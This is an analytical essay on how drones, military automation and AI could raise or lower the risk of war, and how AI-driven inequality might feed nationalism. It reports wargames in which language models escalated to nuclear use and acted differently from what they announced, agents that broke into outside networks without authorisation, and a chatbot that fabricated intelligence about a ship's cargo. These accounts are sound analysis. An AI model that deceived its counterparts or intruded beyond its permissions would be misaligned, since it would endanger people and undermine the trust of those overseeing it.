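### When the only loss is a machine

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran a series of wargames in which national security professionals faced the same crisis, except that some groups lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. The groups that lost the drone retaliated less. With no crew killed or captured, they had less reason to be angry and were under less pressure to respond with force.

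In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States responded with a protest. No one can know what would have happened in either case if a crew had died.

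Drones can also provoke a violent response, and whether they do seems to depend on whether people die. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A state that sends machines into a crisis can bear its own losses more easily, but if the machines kill someone, the other side has no such reason for restraint.

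In his 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg combines the wargames with surveys and with case studies of American and Israeli drone operations. He concludes that drones make states use force more often, but that each operation is less likely to grow into a larger conflict. This supports what Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue about how often evenly matched states will use force, but contradicts what they argue about escalation.

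Nobody has measured how much drones reduce the chance that an incident leads to war, or how much they increase the number of incidents, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Suppose that two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The risk of war is about 18 per cent a year. If drones cut the chance per incident to 0.4 per cent but lead to 40 incidents a year, the risk falls to about 15 per cent. With 60 incidents, it rises to about 21 per cent. Drones are safer in this example only if they multiply the number of incidents by less than about five.

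Lin-Greenberg's evidence is mostly about drones with people in control. An autonomous weapon could attack the wrong target or act faster than anyone can restrain it, and a government might then face a crisis it did not choose.

### Do drones favour attack or defence?

New weapons that make ground easier to hold than to take can make war less attractive, even if the weapons are cheap. Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much milder when defence has the advantage, since a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. He added that it helps if states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drones can't be sorted this way, because the same model can stop an advance or support one.

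In the ground war in Ukraine, drones have mostly helped the defender. The Ukrainian deputy defence minister quoted by RBC-Ukraine says they can hit almost anything that moves in a zone up to 20 kilometres deep, and that the aim is to extend it to 100 kilometres. Russian assault groups once had dozens of people and now often have only a few, according to Firsov in UA.News. By about mid-2026 the Russian advance had almost stopped. Military analysts attribute this to strikes on supply routes behind the front, according to a Reuters report relayed in Digi24's *Obiectivul comandantului forțelor de drone din Ucraina*.

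Ukraine's drone forces strike mostly close to the front. *USF birds hit over 53 thousand targets in July*, a summary that Censor.NET published in 2026, reports that they claimed to have hit 53,755 targets that month, 95 per cent of them at an average distance of less than four kilometres from the front. Even if the total is too high, such short distances are what one would expect of forces that are mainly trying to stop an advance.

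At long range, drones favour the attacker. Ukrainian drones have reached targets more than 2,000 kilometres inside Russia. In June 2025, Ukraine launched a surprise drone attack on Russian bombers, which it says hit 41 aircraft. Some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along their planned routes. The attack showed that cheap drones can damage expensive equipment standing in the open, and a state with vulnerable airfields could conclude that it should attack before its rival does. Drones may make conquest harder but a sudden strike more tempting, so it is too simple to say that they favour either attack or defence overall.

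American planners hope that drones will help defend Taiwan. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for an invading fleet by filling it with uncrewed systems. Ships crossing open water would be exposed, as Russian vehicles are in Ukraine. However, the strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, well beyond the reach of most FPV drones. China could also use its own drones to blockade the island or attack its defences before a landing. Ukraine's experience gives some reason to expect an invader to suffer heavy losses, but less reason to expect a blockade to fail.

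Wars fought with drones can still kill many people. Ukraine's drone forces claimed to have "eliminated" 11,609 Russian soldiers in July 2026 alone. In TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*, Fedorov credits drone operations with contributing to about 167,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded so far that year. Nobody can verify such claims during the war, and Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate them. But even a much lower figure would mean many casualties in a war fought with millions of cheap drones.

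War is likely to remain costly when both sides have large numbers of drones, which should deter leaders who understand this. But leaders decide based on the cost they expect, and they can underestimate it. Russia, for example, seems to have expected a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A government that has used drones against weaker opponents without losing any of its own people could make a similar mistake about a stronger one.

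## How machine speed and machine error could turn a crisis into war

In a crisis, a government can badly misjudge what has just happened. Sensors detect something, analysts or software work out what it is, a commander chooses a response, and a unit carries out the order. Armed forces are automating parts of every step. This could help cause a war nobody wanted by leaving people too little time to think, hiding what a rival intends, or passing on an error until someone acts on it.

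### From sensor to action

Suppose a rival's missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive. It takes 2 minutes to detect them, 10 to work out what they are and 5 to get an order to the forces that would respond. That leaves leaders 13 minutes to decide. Software that does the analysis in 3 minutes would give them 20. Automation can therefore give leaders more time to think, provided commanders don't use the saved minutes to act sooner. But if faster or closer weapons cut the flight time to 12 minutes, leaders would have only 2 minutes even with the faster analysis, and a government may be tempted to let software decide. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of miscalculation could be especially high when policymakers have to absorb huge streams of AI-generated data under such time pressure.

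Automation also makes actions harder to interpret. When Soviet ships stopped short of the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962, officials in Washington could take it as a decision by Khrushchev. If an uncrewed ship turned toward an American destroyer today, the destroyer's captain could not tell whether a government had ordered the move, an officer had set the software's limits too loosely, or the software had misread the situation.

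Errors that could set off a crisis are common, with or without AI. In December 2024 an American warship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile (New Lines Magazine, *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*). A similar mistake between rivals could start a fight.

In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. American forces were using AI on a large scale to choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: someone missed an intelligence analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information. It is unclear how far AI was to blame. Better software might have found the note, but software can also pass on an old mistake much faster than people.

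American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Air Force Times. Checking each target for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, or seven people working for the full 24 hours. Human checks are therefore possible at this pace, but an armed force has to assign enough people and give them the right records.

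### The "flash war" argument

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent. According to the official investigation, an investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period those firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to what they held. Economists still dispute how much the company's sale mattered.

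Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer warned in a 2017 article, as did Paul Scharre in his 2018 book *Army of None*, that autonomous weapons could interact in a similar way and start a "flash war". A state can test its own weapons against each other, but not against a rival's secret software. Two systems that each behave sensibly in tests might respond to each other in ways that neither designer foresaw, and do serious damage before anyone understands what is happening.

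Machine speed is dangerous only when each side tends to hit back harder than it was hit. If each side answers an attack with 20 per cent more force than it received, the force after 20 responses is 38 times the original. If people take a day over each response, they have almost three weeks to notice and stop, but if machines take a second, people have only 20 seconds. If each side instead answers with 20 per cent less force, the exchange shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original size after 20 responses, however fast the machines are.

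The comparison with the stock market understates the danger in some ways. In 2010 the Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Two states at war have no authority above them that could stop both their forces at once, and they cannot undo the sinking of a ship.

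In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trade takes a fraction of a second, but ships and drones need time to travel, and they run out of ammunition. Trading programs act without asking permission, while most armed forces can keep their weapons from firing until someone authorises an attack. The comparison fits best where machines can act on each other almost instantly, as in cyber attacks or between air defences and drones already close together. Such a clash could be over before leaders heard about it, but they would still have to decide whether to send more forces, which would leave time to ask what happened. A literal flash war is therefore less likely than a sudden clash that leaves two angry governments with casualties to explain.

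### The Chinese ship

The best-known case of AI error in a confrontation between nuclear powers happened slowly and with people involved at every stage. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American armed forces in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

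The error began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable, as Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes.

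American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI. The chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation did not go ahead.

This account rests on unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four of them described the move toward an interception, but only two said that personnel were preparing to board. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether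 the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter little, because the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick", according to a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and the strike on the Iranian school. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

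The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source, and two earlier incidents give reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it, and it waited at sea for about three weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China was furious. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners had marked the wrong building as the target. Neither incident led to war. A mistaken boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous than the *Yinhe* dispute, because armed Americans would have forced their way onto the ship during a war, but a severe diplomatic crisis still seems more likely than war.

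These older cases also show that false intelligence can arise without a chatbot, but AI may make it more frequent. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says that more than 1.3 million people in the Defense Department had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in ten million led to a false report that set off a military operation, there would have been several such operations in that time. One of CNN's sources said that the error about the ship was not an isolated case of AI producing false intelligence.

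### What human supervision did and did not do

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), the journalist Sam Biddle stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. People asked the chatbot the question, sent out its answer and planned the operation. This supervision did not help until someone examined the evidence behind the report. Nobody has publicly explained why officials examined it when they did, so it is hard to know whether a routine procedure worked or the United States was lucky.

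Adding more people to the chain may help less than it seems to. If three officers check a report independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of catching an error, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But if they all trust the report because of its format, whatever fools one of them will fool the others too, and the chance that all three miss the error could be as high as 30 per cent. The second use of AI in the ship case did harm in this way, by making a chatbot's guess look like the work of a trained analyst.

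Officials told CNN that the American government has no single set of rules for verifying information from AI before using it in operations. Intelligence veterans also described growing pressure to produce reports quickly, and said younger analysts may trust AI tools too readily. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi, a Chinese academic, who made a similar point about putting speed before verification.

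The case partly supports human supervision. People caught the mistake, and they had time to do so because aircraft and boarding parties take a while to get into position. An automated system that could act on the report within seconds would have left them no time to catch it.

### Wargames with people and machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, includes a wargame set in a future East Asia where all sides had many autonomous systems. The human players sometimes gave their machines more autonomy to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter a rival better than uncrewed ones. But the game was exploratory, and different players might have behaved differently.

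In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, in scenarios that began peacefully, with an invasion or with a cyber attack. All five escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training companies use to make models follow instructions and avoid harm.

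Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. Companies have long since replaced the models used in these studies, so the findings are now mainly of historical interest.

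In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, models led two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, with full nuclear war at 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

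| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games in which it reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nuclear threats more often led to further escalation than to compliance. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

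In scenarios without a deadline, the median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median was 900 and it won six out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a win-loss split at least this favourable to the deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. The result still resembles the logic of preventive war, because the losing side took greater risks when its defeat was about to become final.

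Payne's simulation also included accidents, which had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the model whose choice was replaced was told. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, an accident had escalated a less extreme choice (a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), though three of the paper's footnotes describe full nuclear war as the model's choice. Only Gemini chose it. The accidents were so destructive because GPT-5.2 was already close to the top of the escalation scale. An equally large error early in a crisis would leave more room to recover.

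The models were often deceptive. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once the crisis became nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of one game, then launched a nuclear attack near the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2's actions did not match its statements, but still predicted a conventional attack. A model advising a leader might likewise describe a rival accurately and still mispredict what the rival will do.

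### Why games are weak evidence about governments

The rules of Payne's simulation may explain some of the aggression. Every game had a winner, and a model could win outright by nuclear escalation. In a real crisis, a government that launches a nuclear attack on a nuclear power should expect to lose its own cities. Leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in every crisis since 1945, while these models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games. This gap suggests that the simulation left out much of what restrains governments.

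A language model in a game has no family or country to lose, and may treat the crisis as a story or a contest. It acts alone, whereas a president has to deal with generals, allies, legislators and public opinion. Small changes to its instructions might also change its choices. Twenty-one games between three models are too few to show how much the results depend on such details, and the percentages are not estimates of the risk of war.

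Games with human players have some of the same problems, because the players don't face the consequences of their choices. But the players are at least human, as the people making the real decision would be. Games between models are more useful as tests of possible advisers. If a model advises a leader never to make a concession in many different scenarios, a government has good reason not to rely on it in a crisis, even if no government would let it give orders.

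### Nuclear warning and command

Automation matters most in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and pass on orders to retaliate. An alarm from a warning system is much more convincing in a crisis. A system might detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a hundred, the same alarm is 99 per cent likely to be real. Leaders who mistakenly think the chance of attack is that high will be almost as sure that a false alarm is real.

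People have sometimes been right to distrust machines. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. A computer could have applied Petrov's rule, but only if a designer had thought to program it. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI might overlook factors that people grasp intuitively, or that an adversary might deliberately trick it.

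States have reasons to automate their nuclear forces. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system that Western writers call the "dead hand". Once leaders had switched it on, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, a small crew in a bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch. Such a system can make a mistake irreversible, but it can also make war less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less need to fire on an uncertain warning.

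Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that automation may make nuclear threats more credible, because it leaves people less control. A leader who might back down can therefore gain from handing the decision to a machine. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. The states most afraid of a rival's AI may therefore be the most willing to rely on their own AI. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that every nuclear power would keep people in control, although several have given assurances that they will.

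### Could an AI agent's break-in look like an attack?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' networks without authorisation. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Australian case was the first to raise the prospect of AI systems causing hostile actions without a political decision.

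Governments have mistaken intrusions by private individuals for a rival's work. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. Investigators identified them before the suspicion had serious consequences, but the case shows how readily officials connect an intrusion with a crisis they already face.

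An AI agent's intrusion could be even harder to interpret. Suppose Chinese investigators traced one to an American AI company during a crisis over Taiwan. The company might say a test had gone wrong, but if the American government had ordered the attack, it would want the company to say the same thing. China would also have some reason to doubt that the company was independent of the American government. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions several recent deals that give the American armed forces access to companies' AI technology. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese company's explanation.

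The Australian case is a poor guide to how this would go, because Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. The breach became public about three months after it happened, but in a crisis a company might have to admit an error and hand over convincing records within hours.

Even a government that blamed its rival would probably not start a war over stolen data or a damaged website. After Russia's large SolarWinds espionage campaign was discovered in 2020, the United States imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. The danger is greater if an agent enters a network that controls missiles, warning systems or military communications, because the intrusion could look like the start of a disarming attack. Governments also order secret intrusions themselves, and Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already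 compromised its systems, and so overestimate its own strength.

A state could therefore easily mistake an accidental intrusion for an attack, but war would be likely only if the two sides were already in a crisis and the target was important enough. No such case has occurred.

### How better information could prevent mistakes

AI could also prevent some of these errors. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that general AI might be less prone than people to the emotions and limited attention that distort decisions in a crisis. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Software that alerted the crew to the contradiction might have saved the airliner.

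In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like it might be an American missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar operators. A system that connected the notice with the radar signal could have identified the rocket in seconds. The missed note about the Iranian school seems to have been a similar failure.

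Fast and accurate tracking has already calmed at least one crisis. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Poland, a member of NATO, and early reports blamed Russia. The next day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Without good evidence, they would have had to decide how to respond to what looked like a Russian attack on the alliance.

Additional sensors are especially useful in nuclear warning. In the earlier example, an alarm during a crisis was 99 per cent likely to be real. If a second, independent system of the same quality detects nothing, the probability falls to 50 per cent. If a third also detects nothing, it falls to about 1 per cent. But this works only if the systems fail for different reasons, and three AI programs trained on the same data could all make the same mistake.

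In these cases, the truth was already in the records, but people failed to find it or connect it with what they saw. AI is well suited to helping with both tasks. In the ship case, the chatbot added a falsehood to the record, and officials had to go back to the original evidence to discover the error. The same software can find overlooked facts or introduce false ones, so its effect on the risk of war depends heavily on whether armed forces use the time it saves to check its answers. The American strategy of January 2026 aims mainly to speed up adoption, partly for fear of falling behind China.

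## How inequality from AI could feed nationalism

Even when officials discover in time that an alarm was false, leaders may struggle to back down if nationalists at home treat every concession as weakness. AI could strengthen such nationalism if it widens inequality within a country and that inequality makes people more nationalist. Economists study AI's effect on work with payroll records and official surveys, while political scientists study nationalism with opinion polls and election results. Hardly any researchers have tracked how people vote after AI sets them back at work.

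### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence that AI is dividing workers comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorted their occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

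Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, and firms did not adjust base pay in the same way. The decline appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace human work. Where they use it mainly as an aid, employment has held steady or grown, especially for experienced staff. Young workers may be more exposed because language models learn from written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while older colleagues know things that nobody has written down. If so, AI would widen the gap between established workers and people trying to start a career.

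The effect on the whole workforce is still small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would amount to about 1 per cent of all jobs in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of job losses across the economy and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap among young people. In one comparison, young people's employment differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

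Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence in the American government's monthly household survey that AI had hurt recent graduates' employment. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 per cent in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, according to a Washington Post story relayed by the Greek outlet Reporter. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* gives a range of 6.3 to 7.8 per cent for earlier summers since 2022. The rate also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

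Both results can be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the household survey, but is missing from the occupations exposed to AI in the payroll data. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that 42 per cent of recent American graduates are underemployed, working in jobs that usually don't require a degree. But that share was close to 40 per cent well before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main reason for it.

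Economists also disagree about the cause of the weak job market for beginners. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming doubts that AI is to blame, and remote work is the main rival explanation. Remote work makes junior staff harder to train and is most common in the same desk jobs that AI affects. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment rose with the availability of remote work. The economist Anders Humlum points to a study of more than 21,000 American firms. NPR reports that the firms that spent most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. Those firms may have been growing anyway, which would explain both the hiring and the spending.

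The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young Americans with and without degrees, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. *The Capability Transfer* cites International Labour Organization figures showing that youth unemployment has also increased in eight of the world's eleven subregions since 2023. The rise therefore probably has a broader cause than AI.

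### Wages, profits and owners

AI could widen inequality much further by moving income from workers to owners. Suppose a firm earns 100, pays 60 in wages and keeps 40. It then replaces workers who earned 10 with software that costs 4. Wages fall to 50, the firm keeps 46 and the software company gets 4. The workers' share of the firm's income has fallen by a sixth, even though nobody who remains at the firm has taken a pay cut. Most of the gain goes to people who are already rich, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all stock.

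Workers' share of income in American business fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947. But it had been falling since about 2000, so most of the decline came before companies had generative AI. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce*, a 2026 paper from the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, argues that AI is reinforcing the decline by raising productivity without raising wages. This is plausible, but so far the trend would look much the same if AI had no effect.

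Some evidence also suggests that AI can make workers more equal. In an earlier study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. The least experienced agents became about a third more productive, while the best hardly improved. This narrows the gap between people who have the job, but it may not help those the firm no longer hires.

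### Inequality between countries

Access to AI varies much more between countries than between workers. In its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, the United Nations trade agency UNCTAD estimated that the United States had about a third of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers and more than half of their combined computing power. One hundred companies, mostly American and Chinese, funded 40 per cent of business research and development worldwide. Microsoft, which sells AI, estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 per cent in poorer ones.

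The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could widen the income gap between countries after decades in which many poorer ones had been catching up. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies but only 26 per cent in low-income ones. Poorer countries may therefore suffer less disruption, but they would also gain less, since AI makes people more productive in many of the affected jobs.

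So far, the people with the least access to AI do not seem to resent it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper, cites a survey of 47 countries in which 74 per cent of respondents in Nigeria, which has very little computing power, thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. The figure was 69 per cent in China and only 35 per cent in the United States, which has the most computing power.

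Inequality between countries could feed nationalism more directly than inequality within them, because the people who gain from it are foreigners. When American companies sell AI to a European or Indian firm, part of what local workers used to earn goes abroad, where the local government can't easily tax it. A politician can truthfully describe this as dependence on another nation. Chinese leaders can make a stronger complaint, because American controls on advanced chips are a deliberate attempt to hold China back. No study has measured how much such grievances change public opinion.

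### Does inequality make people more nationalist?

Governments of unequal countries have a reason to promote nationalism. Citizens who compare themselves with richer compatriots may demand that the rich pay more, but they may not make the comparison if they think of the nation as one family. The state can encourage this feeling through schools, public holidays and broadcasting. In *Diversionary Nationalism*, Solt (2011) tested this idea by matching surveys from countries around the world over a quarter of a century with estimates of income inequality. His model separated the effects of people's own circumstances from those of their country. People expressed more nationalist sentiment where incomes were less equal, which Solt considered powerful support for the theory.

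*Why does patriotism prevail?*, a study of 93 countries by other researchers, also links greater inequality to greater national pride. According to *Income Inequality, International Migration, and National Pride* (2013), inequality raises pride among the poor, particularly in countries where many of the poor are migrants.

A competing theory predicts that inequality divides a nation by class, because redistribution becomes the main dispute. Suppose five people have incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the government taxes everyone at 25 per cent and shares the money equally, each receives 1. The person in the middle pays 0.75 and so gains 0.25. If AI then doubles the richest person's income to 20, each receives 1.5, and the person in the middle gains 0.75. Redistribution is now worth three times as much to the voter whose support decides a majority. The theory therefore implies that AI should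 lead people to argue about taxes rather than about foreigners.

People don't always vote this way, and one reason may be that they also want to belong to a group they can be proud of. In a 2009 model, the economist Moses Shayo assumed that people identify more with a group if it has high status and if they resemble its other members. As an invented example, suppose that a group's worth to a poor worker is its status minus the worker's distance from its average member. The worker's class has a status of 0.5 and a distance of 0.1, so it is worth 0.4. The nation has a status of 0.8 and a distance of 0.5, so it is worth 0.3, and the worker identifies with the class. Inequality then lowers the status of the class to 0.3, which makes it worth 0.2, and also moves the worker further from the average citizen. If that distance grows to 0.55, the nation is worth 0.25 and the worker switches to it,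 but if it grows to 0.65, the nation is worth only 0.15 and the worker stays with the class.

Shayo's reasoning can therefore support either outcome, depending on whether the poor still feel that they share a country with the rich. In Solt's theory governments promote nationalism, while in Shayo's poor people adopt it themselves. *Inequality, Elite Messaging and National Pride* (2014) suggests that the two processes may reinforce each other. On the class theory, a 2015 study concluded that low-income Americans in more unequal areas were more likely to see the country as divided into haves and have-nots. *Economic Inequality and Class Consciousness* (Solt, Hu and colleagues, 2017) disputes that finding.

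The survey results fit Solt's and Shayo's theories better than the class theory, but they don't establish that a rise in inequality would make a particular country more nationalist. Inequality varies much more between countries than within one country over a few decades, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing countries that also differ in many other ways. The study of 93 countries found less national pride in more developed and globalised countries, so if AI made a country both richer and less equal, the two effects could cancel out. Denmark and Austria have fairly even incomes by international standards, yet both have had large radical-right parties. China's leaders promoted nationalism through a campaign of patriotic education, but they began it after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and fear of opposition explains it at least as well as inequality does.

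These studies also rely heavily on national pride, and pride without hostility to other countries may have little effect on foreign policy.

### Factory robots and the radical right

Studies of industrial robots avoid some of these problems because they look at votes and a specific economic shock. *We Were The Robots* (2019), by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, covers elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Their later paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), covers 13 countries from 1999 to 2015.

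They could not simply compare people by their current jobs, because a man who lost his place in a car factory and now drives a van would look as if robots had never affected him. They therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had in the labour market before automation, and combined this with how easily machines could do each job and how fast the country was installing robots.

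For example, suppose factory jobs score 0.8 for ease of automation and other jobs score 0.3. Someone with a 40 per cent chance of factory work has an average score of 0.5, while someone with a 10 per cent chance scores 0.35. If the country's pace of adoption is 2, multiplying by it gives exposures of 1.0 and 0.7. If the pace doubles, the gap between them doubles too, from 0.3 to 0.6. If exposure to robots moves people to the right, the difference in how the two groups vote should also widen.

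Another difficulty is that the pace of adoption may depend on politics or the economy. A recession, for example, could both delay investment in robots and help radical parties. In the 2019 paper, Anelli and colleagues therefore predicted each country's adoption from the pace in other countries, which should reflect technological progress rather than local conditions. This method would still mislead if something else affected the same industries everywhere at once. Competition from Chinese imports is the most obvious possibility, but in the 2021 study the result held when they accounted for globalisation.

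People more exposed to robots were more supportive of nationalist and radical-right parties. They also felt worse off, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics. This is fairly strong evidence that automation caused part of the shift toward these parties.

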